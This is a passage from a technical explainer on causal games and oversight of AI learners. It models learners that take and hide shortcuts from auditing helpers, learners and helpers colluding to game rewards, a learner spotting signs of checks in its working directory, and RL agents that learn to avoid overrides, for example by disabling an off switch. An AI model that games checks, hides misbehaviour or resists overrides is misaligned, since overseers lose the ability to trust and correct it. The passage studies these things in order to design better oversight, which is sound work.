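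The checking game also assumes that a check always finds a shortcut if there is one, which is a more optimistic assumption than Gans and Holden's model makes. We can relax it by letting the learner hide a shortcut completely, which lowers its payoff by 0.3. A hidden shortcut then gives the learner 0.7, more than honest work does, so the learner is never honest. In equilibrium, it hides 80% of its shortcuts and leaves 20% in the open, while the helper checks 30% of the work. The overseer rejects only 6% of the work, down from 8%, although all of the work is now bad. A larger penalty for getting caught wouldn't restore honest work, because the learner can still get 0.7 by hiding its shortcuts.

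Gans and Holden likewise find that penalties alone may fail if the agent can easily erase the evidence. More frequent audits deter some violations in their model, but they also give the remaining violators more reason to hide what they did. A drop in detected violations is therefore weak evidence of better behaviour. Drawing on the paper, Market Business News recommends keeping logs where the agent has no permission to change them.

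The paper also considers tasks that the agent can't complete legitimately. If stopping earns nothing and the worst consequence of cheating is losing the task's reward, the agent loses nothing by cheating. In the checking game, stopping is worth 0 and a shortcut is worth 1 − q, so cheating is better unless the helper checks every time. A reward of 0.6 for honestly reporting that the task is impossible would restore the original incentives. The reward has to be limited to tasks that really are impossible, or a learner may report failure on tasks it could do. Gans and Holden's results are theoretical, and they haven't tested these controls on deployed agents.

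### Subgames and empty threats

When the helper sees the work, the learner is honest because of how the helper would respond to a shortcut. The learner takes no shortcut, so the helper never has to respond. A Nash equilibrium barely restricts what players would do in situations that never arise, so it can depend on a threat that a player would have no reason to carry out.

Suppose the overseer cuts the helper's reward for finding a shortcut from 1 to 0.1. The helper still sees the work, and checking still lowers its payoff by 0.2. Consider a policy profile in which the learner is always honest and the helper checks shortcuts but not honest work. The learner gets 0.6 and would get 0 from a shortcut. The helper gets 0 and can't do better while the learner is honest. Neither gains by changing its policy alone, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. But if the learner did take a shortcut, the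 helper would get 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 from checking it and 0 from skipping the check, so its threat to check shortcuts is not credible.

*Subgame perfection*, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, excludes such threats by requiring a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. In a game tree, a subgame starts at one point and includes everything that can follow. It can't include only part of an information set, because a player who can't tell two points apart has to choose the same way at both.

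Hammond and colleagues define subgames for MAIDs in their 2021 paper. A set of nodes forms the basis of a subgame if it meets two conditions:

- It contains every node on every directed path between two of its members.
- It contains everything relevant to the decisions in it, including the probability tables of chance and utility nodes as well as other decision rules.

The test for relevance in the second condition is *r-reachability*, which extends s-reachability to chance and utility nodes. Nodes outside the set may have arrows into it, and each combination of these nodes' values gives a separate copy of the subgame.

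When the helper sees the work, the nodes Check, Finding and Helper's payoff meet both conditions. Work has arrows into this set, so there is one copy for honest work and one for shortcuts. If the reward is 0.1, the helper's only best choice in the copy for shortcuts is to skip. A subgame-perfect helper therefore never checks, and the learner expects this and always takes the shortcut. If the reward is 1, the helper would gain 0.8 by carrying out its threat, so the honest outcome is subgame perfect.

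Both versions have a safe Nash equilibrium, so proving that one exists doesn't show that the helper would have any incentive to respond if the learner misbehaved.

A MAID can have more subgames than the corresponding game tree, so subgame perfection can exclude more empty threats in the MAID. Suppose that tasks are easy or hard, and honest work reduces the learner's payoff by 0.4 on an easy task and 0.5 on a hard one. The learner knows the difficulty, but the helper sees only whether the work is honest. The reward for a find is again 0.1. The game tree branches on difficulty first, so each of the helper's information sets includes points from both branches. We can't cut off part of the tree without splitting an information set, which means the only subgame is the whole game. Every Nash equilibrium of the tree is therefore subgame perfect, including the one with the empty threat.

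In the MAID, difficulty affects only the learner's payoff, so once the helper has seen the work, difficulty doesn't affect the value of a check. Check, Finding and Helper's payoff still form a subgame, and subgame perfection still excludes the threat. Hammond and colleagues give an example with four proper subgames (subgames smaller than the whole game), none of which appears in the tree. MAID subgames also don't have to include everything downstream. If a later decision has no effect on an earlier player's payoff, we can solve the earlier decision without it.

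Hammond and colleagues also prove that converting between a MAID and a game tree preserves Nash equilibria. A subgame-perfect equilibrium of the MAID is always subgame perfect in the tree, but one of the tree may not be subgame perfect in the MAID, as in the example with easy and hard tasks. Anyone who claims that an oversight scheme has a safe subgame-perfect equilibrium should therefore specify the representation.

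### Allowing for small mistakes

Subgame perfection adds nothing when every decision relies on every other, because the game then has no smaller part to solve separately. *Trembling-hand perfection*, also due to Selten, can still narrow down the equilibria. It is defined using versions of the game in which each player has a small chance of choosing any option by mistake. A policy profile is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of these versions as the chance of mistakes shrinks to zero.

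Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with two governments whose algorithms decide whether to launch a cyber-attack on each other. Mutual restraint and mutual attack are both Nash equilibria. An attacker gains little, but a government that holds back while the other attacks suffers much more damage. Attacking is the better choice if there is any chance that the other side will attack by mistake. This makes mutual attack the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, even though most people would prefer mutual restraint.

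In the checking game, neither player sees the other's choice. If checks are free, the learner is honest in every Nash equilibrium. The helper is then indifferent between checking and skipping because there are no shortcuts to find, and any checking rate from 40% to 100% can occur in equilibrium. But if the learner takes even one shortcut in a thousand by mistake, checking everything is strictly better for the helper, so the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium has the helper checking all the work.

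The same reasoning excludes the empty threat in the game with easy and hard tasks. If the learner sometimes takes a shortcut by mistake, the helper loses 0.1 each time it carries out its threat, so it prefers not to. Hammond and colleagues prove that converting between the tree and the MAID preserves trembling-hand perfection, so it excludes the threat in both.

### Players that forget

All of this becomes harder if players forget. For example, suppose the helper runs in two separate sessions, one for each of two files, and is limited to one check, while the learner has to take a shortcut in exactly one file. The helper gets 1 if it checks that file and not the other, and 0 otherwise. The learner gets 1 whenever the helper gets 0. This game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies, where each session randomises separately.

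To see why, suppose the helper checks the first file with probability a and the second with probability b. It succeeds with probability a(1 − b) if the shortcut is in the first file and b(1 − a) if it is in the second. If the learner favours one file, the helper's best response is to check that file every time, and the learner then switches to the other. If the learner picks each file half the time, the helper's chance of success is ½(a + b − 2ab). This reaches its maximum of one half only when the helper always checks one file and never the other. The learner can then put the shortcut in the unchecked file every time. So for any pair of policies, at least one player can do better by changing its policy.

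The game has an equilibrium if the two sessions share a coin toss. The helper then checks each file half the time, never both, and catches half the shortcuts. If the sessions randomise separately, the helper can guarantee catching at most a quarter of them. The shared toss gives the helper a *mixed policy*, which is a probability distribution over complete deterministic policies from which a player draws once.

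A mixed policy doesn't help every forgetful player. An *absent-minded* player faces the same decision more than once without knowing whether it has faced it before, as a model might if the overseer restored it to a saved state and repeated the question. Suppose the overseer asks twice and rewards the model only if it raises a flag exactly once. Under a mixed policy, the model draws a deterministic policy at the start, so it responds the same way both times and never gets the reward. If it instead flips a fair coin each time, it succeeds half the time. Hammond and colleagues represent absent-mindedness in a MAID with one decision node for the player's decision rule and a separate chance node for each time the player applies it.

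Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, shows how to solve MAIDs with forgetful and absent-minded players, using mixed policies and two kinds of *correlated equilibrium*. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a recommendation based on a shared random signal, and no player gains by ignoring its recommendation. An overseer could coordinate two helper sessions this way by putting the same random number in both prompts. The overseer would have to hide the number from the learner, which would otherwise know which file was safe to cheat on.

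### What computers can solve

Finding which decisions are relevant is quick. Koller and Milch show that the time to build a relevance graph grows only with the square of the number of nodes. Solving the groups is the slow part, because the tree for a group grows exponentially with the number of decisions and observed variables in it, and no known algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium quickly in every large game, even with only two players.

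Perfect recall adds decision contexts, but it also lets an algorithm optimise a player's decisions one at a time, starting with the last, when the other players' policies are fixed. The two-session helper shows why this can fail without perfect recall. If neither session checks its file, the helper gets nothing. Whether one session should start checking depends on what the other does, so an algorithm may have to compare whole policies. Fox analyses the complexity of the main decision problems for MAIDs and identifies cases that remain tractable.

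PyCID is an open-source Python library for working with these models. Hammond et al. (2021) describe an early version, and Hammond et al. (2023) use a more extensive one in their work on causal games. Given a MAID with its probabilities and payoffs, the 2021 version draws the diagram and its relevance graph and groups the mutually relevant decisions. It then works backwards through the subgames to find subgame-perfect equilibria. If a subgame reduces to a single decision, the library finds the best decision rule directly. Otherwise, it converts the subgame into a game tree and passes it to Gambit, an established program for solving games.

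Hammond and colleagues use this procedure to find all the *pure* subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no player randomises. This is enough for the game in which the helper sees the work. The original checking game has no pure equilibrium, so solving it requires a solver that also looks for mixed equilibria. The library can export the game to Gambit for this. The procedure takes no longer than solving the equivalent tree and is often exponentially faster.

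## Causal games: changing the game before or after the players choose

An equilibrium describes play under one set of rules, but the people running an oversight scheme also need to know what would happen if they changed the rules, for example by ordering more checks, penalizing the learner or rewarding the helper more. A MAID can predict the effects of such changes only if its arrows represent causes. In the example of the critic that complains about flawed programs, a network with an arrow from "complaint" to "flaw" can reproduce the same probabilities as one with an arrow from "flaw" to "complaint", but it wrongly implies that silencing the critic would change the number of flaws.

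A *causal game* is a MAID that becomes a causal Bayesian network whatever policies the players use. An intervention on a node replaces only that node's probability table and affects only that node and those downstream of it. A *hard* intervention, such as do(Approval = yes), sets the node to one value. A *soft* intervention gives the node a new table and may also change its parents. For example, a soft intervention might lead an overseer who relied on the helper's findings to read the work too.

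### Predictions, interventions and counterfactuals

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of question, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Predictions need only a MAID, interventions need a causal game, and counterfactuals need a more detailed model called a structural causal game.

A *prediction* draws a conclusion from an observation. In the equilibrium of the checking game, the learner takes a shortcut in 20% of its work and the helper checks 40% of the work, so a piece of approved work has about a 13% chance of being a shortcut.

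An *intervention* changes something from outside. Suppose a manager overrides the overseer and approves one piece of work whatever the helper found. That piece is a shortcut with probability 20%, because the manager's approval carries no information about it. Now suppose the manager promises in advance to approve everything. A shortcut then always gives the learner 1, while honest work gives it 0.6, so the learner always takes shortcuts. The probability of a shortcut is 13% if we observe an approval, 20% if we force one, and 100% if the learner knows in advance that we will force it.

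A *counterfactual* asks what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose the overseer approved a piece of work, and nobody recorded whether the helper checked it. Would the overseer still have approved it after a check? The calculation has three steps:

1. Update beliefs using the evidence. Given the approval, the work is a shortcut with probability 13%, so it is honest with probability 87%.
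2. Make the change, which here means setting Check to "check".
3. Work out the result. Honest work would still pass and a shortcut would fail, so the answer is 87%.

Without the evidence, the answer would be different. If the helper has to check a randomly chosen piece of work, the overseer approves it with probability 80%.

In a *structural causal game*, each node has a hidden parent that contains all of its randomness, so the node's parents together determine its value exactly. The checking game needs hidden parents only for the players' random choices. If checks missed one shortcut in ten, Finding would also need a hidden parent to determine whether a check would miss this particular shortcut. The counterfactual calculation keeps the hidden parents' values the same while it changes something else.

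When players choose at random, it can be unclear what they would have done in different circumstances. Suppose the helper checks 40% of the work when the learner sounds confident and also 40% when it sounds doubtful. The helper checked a piece about which the learner sounded doubtful, and we want to know whether it would have checked if the learner had sounded confident. If the helper draws one random number per task and compares it with a threshold, it certainly would have. If it makes a separate draw for each tone, the probability is 40%. The helper behaves the same way in both cases, so no amount of data on how often it checks could show which method it uses. Hammond and colleagues assume separate draws unless there is some reason to think otherwise. Anyone who wants to replay an incident with an AI helper would need to know how the software generates its randomness.

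### The mechanised checking game

In an ordinary causal model, we can change one probability table and assume the others stay the same. This assumption fails in games because players choose their decision rules in response to each other and to the payoffs. A *mechanised game* shows these responses by adding a parent to every node. The new parent of a decision represents the player's decision rule, and the new parent of any other node represents that node's probability table.

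The checking game has six nodes, so its mechanised version has twelve. The extra parent of Work holds the learner's shortcut rate, and the extra parent of Check holds the helper's checking rate. The other four hold the tables for Finding, Approval and the two payoffs. If each player gives a best response to the other, the decision rules need these incoming arrows:

| Decision rule | Responds to |
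|---|---|
| Learner's shortcut rate | Helper's checking rate; tables for Finding, Approval and Learner's payoff |
| Helper's checking rate | Learner's shortcut rate; tables for Finding and Helper's payoff |

These arrows run from an influence to the rule that responds to it, the opposite direction to those in the relevance graph above. Each of the two rates has an arrow to the other, so the mechanised game contains a cycle, even though the original diagram can't. The table for Approval has no arrow into the helper's rule because the helper's reward depends on its findings, regardless of how the overseer uses them. A change to approval can still affect the helper indirectly, by changing how often the learner takes shortcuts.

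A *rationality relation* specifies which decision rules a player might choose, given everything that its rule responds to. It can allow several rules, since a player is sometimes indifferent between them. For example, when the helper checks 40% of the work, every shortcut rate is a best response for the learner. An equilibrium is a policy profile that satisfies all the relations. Relations other than best response can represent players that settle for a nearly optimal policy or choose at random.

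The choice of relation affects which arrows the graph needs. When the helper sees the work before deciding whether to check it, its rule depends on the learner's rule under plain best responses. Subgame perfection removes this dependence because it requires the helper's rule to be right for both kinds of work.

Researchers also use mechanised graphs to detect which parts of a system behave like agents. Here, the graphs mainly show how changing one part of the game affects the players' policies.

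### Changes that players can adapt to

Players know about a *pre-policy intervention* when they choose their policies, so they can adapt to it. A *post-policy intervention* comes after they have chosen, so they keep the same policies. The distinction depends on what the players know when they choose, not on the order of moves in the game. To calculate the effect of a pre-policy intervention, we change the game and then solve it. For a post-policy intervention, we solve the original game and then make the change. In the mechanised game, pre-policy interventions act on the nodes for decision rules and tables, and post-policy interventions act on the ordinary nodes.

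Training a model is roughly like choosing a policy. If a company adds new checks after a model's weights are fixed, the intervention is post-policy, but it becomes pre-policy if the company then retrains the model under those checks. A prompt that announces the checks is harder to classify, because the weights stay the same but the model may have learned to respond to such announcements. It is clearer to draw the announcement as a chance node with an information link to the learner's decision.

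Suppose the overseer fixes the checking rate at 50%. This removes the arrows into the helper's rule, so the helper no longer responds to the learner. If the learner knows about the change, a shortcut is worth 0.5 to it and honest work 0.6, so it stops taking shortcuts. If its policy is already set, it still takes shortcuts in 20% of the work. The helper misses half of them, so undetected shortcuts make up 10% of all work, down from 12%.

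If the helper checks 30% of the work, a shortcut is worth 0.7, so a learner that knows the rate always takes one, and the unchecked 70% of the work consists of undetected shortcuts. A learner that doesn't know the rate keeps taking shortcuts 20% of the time, and undetected shortcuts rise to 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% of the work.

| Checking rate | Learner's policy | Shortcuts | Undetected shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
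| 50% | Adapts | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | Already set | 20% | 10% |
| 30% | Adapts | 100% | 70% |
| 30% | Already set | 20% | 14% |

A trial on a frozen model would therefore be misleading. Cutting the checking rate from 40% to 30% would let through only 2 percentage points more undetected shortcuts in the trial, but 58 points more after retraining. The trial would also understate the benefit of more checks, because a frozen model can't learn to take fewer shortcuts in response.

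The jump at 40% occurs because the example has a single learner with known payoffs, but it shows how important a margin of safety is. If honest work reduced the learner's payoff by 0.55 instead of 0.4, honest work would be worth 0.45. A learner facing checks on half its work would then always take the shortcut, and 50% of all work would be undetected shortcuts. An overseer who chose a 50% rate based on the lower figure would have made things much worse.

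The overseer also has to make the helper check at the chosen rate. When the learner is honest, checking at a rate of 50% lowers the helper's payoff by an average of 0.1 per piece of work and never earns it a reward, so a helper free to choose would stop checking.

### Why the fine backfires

Overseers can also change the payoffs and let both players adapt. Suppose a learner caught taking a shortcut pays a fine of 1, in addition to losing the approval. With checking rate q, a shortcut now gives the learner 1 with probability 1 − q and −1 with probability q, for an expected value of 1 − 2q. The learner randomises only if this equals the value of honest work:

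0.6 = 1 − 2q, so q = 0.2.

The helper's payoffs haven't changed, so it still randomises only when shortcuts make up 20% of the work. The fine therefore halves the checking rate but leaves the shortcut rate at 20%, much as the larger penalty did in the solver–auditor example. Undetected shortcuts rise from 12% to 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of all work.

The fine backfires because the helper has reason to check only when the learner takes enough shortcuts. If the learner took shortcuts less than 20% of the time, checking wouldn't be worthwhile, so the helper would check less and the learner would take more shortcuts again. A fine makes each check a stronger deterrent, so fewer checks are enough to keep the learner indifferent between taking shortcuts and not. As the fine F grows, the checking rate, 0.4 / (1 + F), falls towards zero and undetected shortcuts rise towards 20%.

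Now suppose the overseer keeps the learner's payoffs the same but raises the helper's reward for a find from 1 to 2. If s is the share of shortcuts, a check is then worth 2s − 0.2, so the helper randomises only if s = 0.1. The learner is still indifferent only if the helper checks 40% of the time. Shortcuts therefore halve to 10%, and undetected shortcuts fall to 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%.

Doubling the reward does not increase what the overseer pays on average. In the original game, the helper finds shortcuts in 8% of the work and earns 1 for each. With the doubled reward, it finds them in 4% and earns 2 for each. The helper earns an average of 0.08 per piece of work in both cases because its earnings exactly offset the cost of checking 40% of the work at 0.2 per check.

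This argument for larger rewards depends on the checks always being right and the helper acting alone. Without reliable checks, rewarding each find would also reward invented ones. If the learner and the helper pooled their payoffs, they would do best under the original reward to take shortcuts and skip the checks, for a joint payoff of 1. Under the doubled reward, they would do better to stage a shortcut and report it every time, for a joint payoff of 1.8.

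The fine does halve the number of checks, which may appeal to an overseer who pays for them. It also works well when the helper can't respond by checking less. If the overseer fixes the rate at 30%, a learner facing no fine always takes the shortcut. With a fine of 1, the shortcut is worth 0.4 and the learner is always honest. So whether to punish the learner more severely depends on who decides how often to check.

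### Changes that only some players know about

So far, either every player who could respond to a change knew about it or none did. Earlier work on causal games imposed this restriction through the order of interventions and policy choices. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) removes it. The paper defines a sound and complete set of primitive interventions, so any more complicated change can be analysed as a combination of them, including changes visible to only some of the players.

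The checking game shows why this matters. The table gives the share of all work that consists of undetected shortcuts, assuming each player keeps its current rule unless it has a reason to change.

| Who adapts | Fine of 1 on the learner | Doubled reward for the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 12% | 12% |
| Learner only | 0% | 12% |
| Helper only | 12% | 0% |
| Both players | 16% | 6% |

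If only the learner adapts to the fine, the helper keeps checking 40% of the work. A shortcut is then worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the learner is always honest. A company that retrained only the learner under the fine would see shortcuts disappear. The problem would not appear until it retrained the helper, which would find no shortcuts and learn to check less. Doubling the helper's reward also looks better at first. When 20% of the work is shortcuts, the helper earns 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 from each check, so it checks everything until the learner adapts.

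Mishra and colleagues apply their framework to mechanism design, in which a designer sets the rules so that self-interested players reach a better outcome. They also apply it to commitment, in which one player fixes its decision rule first and the others respond, as in a Stackelberg equilibrium.

In the checking game, the learner is always honest if the overseer commits the helper to a checking rate slightly above 40%. The helper checks almost exactly as much as in the original equilibrium, where 12% of all work consists of undetected shortcuts. In that equilibrium, the chance of finding shortcuts makes checking worthwhile for the helper. With commitment there are none to find, so the overseer has to reward the helper for the checking itself.

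As in the solver–auditor example, a helper that commits for its own benefit chooses a rate slightly below the threshold, and the learner always takes the shortcut. Here the helper earns almost 0.32 per piece of work, and slightly more than 60% of the work is undetected shortcuts.

The overseer may also be tempted to break its commitment. Once the learner has settled on an honest policy, the overseer can save money by stopping all the checks, and nothing bad happens while that policy lasts. But if the learner later adapts to the missing checks, it takes a shortcut on every piece of work. A long period without problems after the checks stop would show only that the learner hadn't adapted yet.

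### Questions with several answers

A game can have several equilibria, and the same change can have a different effect in each. Hammond and colleagues therefore define the answer to a question as a set of answers, one for each equilibrium. One can then ask whether something is true in every equilibrium, or report the lowest and highest values. An observation rules out equilibria in which it could not occur. The equilibria considered are those of the original game if an intervention is post-policy, and those of the changed game if it is pre-policy.

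In the checking game with free checks, the learner is honest in every equilibrium, but the helper may check anything from 40% to 100% of the work. Suppose the overseer tests the helper by secretly planting a shortcut, which is a post-policy intervention on Work. The shortcut goes undetected with a probability between 0% and 60%, depending on the equilibrium. Two schemes with the same payoffs and equally honest learners could therefore give very different results in this test.

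Hammond and colleagues work through a similar case in the hiring game. A job is worth 5 to the worker, a degree costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy worker 2, and half of all workers are hard-working. Among the equilibria are one in which nobody goes to university and one in which everyone does. There are three different answers to what a worker who goes to university can expect:

- If we observe that a worker went, the expected payoff is 3.5 or 4. The equilibrium in which nobody goes drops out.
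- If someone forces a worker to go without the company's knowledge, the payoff lies between −1.5 and 3.5. Where nobody normally goes, the company may treat a graduate in any way at all.
- If a lottery sends half of all workers and the company knows this, a degree reveals nothing about temperament. The company hires everyone, and the average payoff across all workers is 4.25.

Only one answer is possible when the lottery is publicly known. For oversight, this suggests another reason to announce a change and let the players adapt. A change that breaks the link between a signal and the sender's choices can also remove some of the uncertainty about which equilibrium the players will choose.

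When the players would have adapted to the imagined change, a counterfactual also requires deciding whether to use evidence about the actual equilibrium, since it might help predict the imagined one. Hammond and colleagues usually ignore this evidence and solve the changed game from scratch. They also describe an alternative that keeps every decision rule the change couldn't have affected. This uses more of the evidence but is more complicated to compute, because effects can travel around cycles.

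### Steering a group through one agent

The doubled reward acts only on the helper, but it changes the learner's behaviour too. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a related idea with groups of agents that learn together. The goal is for the group to do its main task and also reach an additional outcome, such as following a particular convention. Guiding every agent may be impractical, so the method guides only one.

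Their method adds a new parent to the target agent's decision. A small neural network, the *pre-policy module*, takes in the agent's observations and a measure of the additional outcome, and passes a signal to the part of the agent that estimates the value of its actions. The target agent is rewarded for the main task and the additional outcome, while the other agents are rewarded only for the main task. Training is meant to raise the probability of the combined result by steering the group towards one of several equilibria. Liu and colleagues prove that a best intervention of this kind exists under some technical conditions. They also prove that some intervention does no harm, but this guarantee is weak because an intervention that changed nothing would satisfy it.

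The experiments used two environments, with five random seeds for each result. In one, simulated particles move at the same time and have to coordinate their positions. The other is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have incomplete information and take turns. Hanabi has many equilibria, and the goal of the main experiment was to establish a convention that human players call "5 Save".

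The comparisons covered several standard learning algorithms, a version that kept the extra reward but removed the pre-policy module, and a version that applied the module to every agent:

- Agents that normally learn independently did about as well with the targeted intervention as agents trained together in the particle environment. In Hanabi they did as well or better.
- The extra reward alone was enough to produce the additional outcome, but the agents did worse on the main task than with the module.
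- Guiding every agent gave similar results on the main task but often failed to produce the additional outcome.
- The targeted method also beat two existing methods, LIIR and LAIES, on the main task.

Liu and colleagues treat high compliance with the convention in Hanabi as strong evidence that the agents reached the preferred equilibrium. Compliance shows that the agents adopted the convention, but testing directly for equilibrium would mean checking whether any agent could gain by abandoning it.

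The experiments don't test the hard part of oversight. All the agents in them want the main task to succeed, and the additional outcome must not conflict with it. A learner under oversight may gain precisely when the helper fails, which would give it a reason to resist or work around the helper's influence. The experimenters could also measure the additional outcome directly and use it as a reward, but scalable oversight exists because the overseer often can't measure what it wants. The method also assumes that the designer knows the structure of the game, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is difficult in realistic settings.

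### Estimating the effects from data

All the figures for the checking game come from known payoffs. In practice, an overseer would have to estimate the effect of a change from records, and records of play at equilibrium may not show it at all. In the original game, shortcuts make up 20% of both checked and unchecked work, because the learner can't tell which work the helper will check. An analyst with perfect records might wrongly conclude that checks don't deter shortcuts. A randomised experiment on individual tasks would give the same result if the learner's policy stayed fixed. To measure deterrence, the overseer has to change the checking rate and let the learner adapt, preferably by training separate learners at different rates.

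Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Games*, study this problem more generally. Their interventions can change a variable, a payoff, the set of players or the rule that selects an equilibrium. They solve the system again after each change, so the interventions resemble pre-policy ones. In linear systems, they show how feedback changes the size of an effect. Suppose a change directly raises Y by 1, each unit of Y raises M by 0.5, and each unit of M raises Y by 0.6. The total effect on Y is 1 / (1 − 0.3), or about 1.43. In their example, an estimate that ignores a common cause gives 2.14.

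Feedback can also make the effect impossible to recover. Dadgostari and Nazemi construct two games whose variables have the same variances and covariances. Forcing a change in one variable has an effect of 0.50 on another in the first game and 0.20 in the second. If the random disturbances are normally distributed, even unlimited passive observation can't distinguish the games. Extra information, such as from experiments, suitable control variables or non-normal disturbances, can resolve the ambiguity.

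These results support the case for experiments, but they don't provide a ready-made oversight method. Many of them concern linear systems with numerical variables, whereas the checking game has choices between two options and players who are indifferent at equilibrium. The theorem on identifying the effects of changes to a linear game also excludes adding a new player, so it doesn't cover how the learner's behaviour would change if the overseer introduced a helper, which may be the overseer's first question.

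## When a trained system counts as a player

The checking game gives the learner a decision node and a utility node, which treats it like a person choosing how to work. A neural network's behavior might not change with the checking rate. If it doesn't, Work should be a chance node, and more checks would catch more shortcuts without deterring any.

### Agents as systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A company that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if its customers became more sensitive to price.

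The definition depends on what a system would do under other conditions, so observing it under one set of conditions isn't enough to tell whether it counts as a player. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses experiments to work out which nodes are decisions, which are utilities and which belong to the same player. The algorithm relies on the mechanised game, where every node has an extra parent representing its decision rule or probability table.

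Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips to the opposite side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. The algorithm treats the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese as three unlabelled variables, and proceeds as follows:

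1. *Find the arrows.* The experimenter changes one thing at a time, holds everything else fixed and sees what responds. If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse learns to go left. If the ice is so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side, it also learns to choose the other direction. The mouse's decision rule therefore responds to both probability tables.
2. *Separate ends from means.* The experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Nothing lies downstream of getting the cheese, so the mouse's response to that table can't depend on any further effect.
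3. *Check that the response is for the sake of its consequences.* The experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse then has no reason to respond to where the cheese is, and the response disappears.
4. *Label the nodes.* The mouse's choice is a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and its position is a chance node. Decisions and utilities connected by responses of this kind belong to the same player.

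Each change must last for many trials so that the mouse can learn about it. A change to a single trial, made after the mouse has finished learning, would be a post-policy intervention and would not show whether the mouse adapts.

The learner in the checking game would count as a player under the same tests, because retraining it under a different checking rate changes how often it takes shortcuts. The learner also responds to how the overseer turns findings into approval, but only if approval affects its payoff. Approval is therefore a chance node, and the learner's payoff is a utility node.

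Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. Two of them are fairly mild: players break ties consistently, and only decisions respond to other parts of the game in the way the tests look for. The other three are more demanding:

- Every player gives a best response in every situation, including situations that arise only off the equilibrium path.
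- The experimenter can make any node depend on its parents in any deterministic way, and the players can learn about the change.
- Each player's decisions affect its own utilities directly or through other nodes, and no two players share a utility.

For an AI company, the second of these would include rewarding the learner for shortcuts and retraining it to see what happens. This is feasible in a small simulation but expensive for a large model. Under weaker conditions, the algorithm still finds the decisions but may also mislabel other nodes as decisions.

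The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, and the blueprint is the decision. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. In the checking game, if the modeller left out the learner's payoff, the learner would seem to value approval for its own sake.

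### Training and deployment

An installed thermostat wouldn't adapt if the heater started cooling the room. But if the designers had known the heater would do this, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only together with the process that created it. In reinforcement learning, they likewise count the training process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy's weights no longer change.

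The checking game therefore needs a different diagram at each stage. Suppose training has reached the equilibrium, with shortcuts in 20% of the work and checks on 40%.

| What is still training | Work | Check | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner and helper | Learner's decision | Helper's decision | 2 |
| Helper only | Chance node, 20% shortcuts | Helper's decision | 1 |
| Neither | Chance node, 20% shortcuts | Chance node, 40% checks | 0 |

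The diagram in the last row is an ordinary causal Bayesian network. It can predict how many shortcuts will get through, but it contains no incentives to analyse until someone retrains one of the models.

A learner with fixed weights may still respond to a prompt that announces checks. If the diagram leaves out the announcement, the learner seems to adapt to the checking rate, so Work looks like a decision node. If the diagram includes the announcement as a parent of Work, the learner follows one fixed conditional probability table, so Work is a chance node.

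The overseer can find out what the learner is responding to by varying the announcement and the checks separately. If the learner responds only to the announcement, it will behave just as well when the announcement is false, but if it has found another sign of the checks, such as a file in its working directory, it will behave worse.

### Learners whose actions an overseer overrides

So far the overseer has only approved or rejected finished work. It might also replace the learner's action, as a safety driver does in a self-driving car. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that some reinforcement learning algorithms ignore such overrides, while others learn to avoid them.

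A Markov decision process is the one-player version of a Markov game. In each state s, the agent's policy π chooses an action a, which earns a reward R(s, a) and leads to a new state. The *modified-action* version adds a function P(a | π, s), the probability that the agent actually carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. Because this function can depend on the whole policy, it can represent an overseer who tests the policy in a simulation, or inspects the network's internal activations, before letting it act.

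Three of the algorithms they study learn a value Q(s, a) for each action, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. They differ in what they assume about the next action:

- *Q-learning* assumes the best available action: Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)], where γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over next actions a′.
- *Virtual Sarsa* assumes the action that the policy would choose if nobody interfered.
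- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that the agent actually carries out, after any override.

Q-learning, virtual Sarsa and empirical Sarsa all assign the result of an override to the replacement action. If the overseer replaces a shortcut with a shutdown, the bad result lowers the value of shutting down, and the shortcut keeps its high value. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa therefore learn the policy that would be best in a world without overrides. Empirical Sarsa takes account of overrides at later steps but not at the current one. *Evolution strategies* take account of every override because they try out variations on a whole policy and favour those with a higher total reward.

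Langlois and Everitt prove that the simplest versions of the first three algorithms converge to these policies if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Empirical Sarsa also requires a stable solution, which doesn't always exist. An overseer who always blocks an action breaks the first condition, because the agent never tries that action.

Each algorithm has its own influence diagram, which represents the problem the algorithm effectively solves rather than the real environment. All the diagrams have an arrow from a node for the override rule to the policy, because the policy may depend on it. The diagrams differ in whether the override rule also affects the actions.

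| Algorithm | Arrows from the override rule to actions | How the agent may avoid overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | None | It has no incentive to |
| Empirical Sarsa | Later actions only | Reach states with fewer overrides, for instance by disabling an off switch |
| Evolution strategies | All actions | The same, or change the policy so that it doesn't trigger an override |

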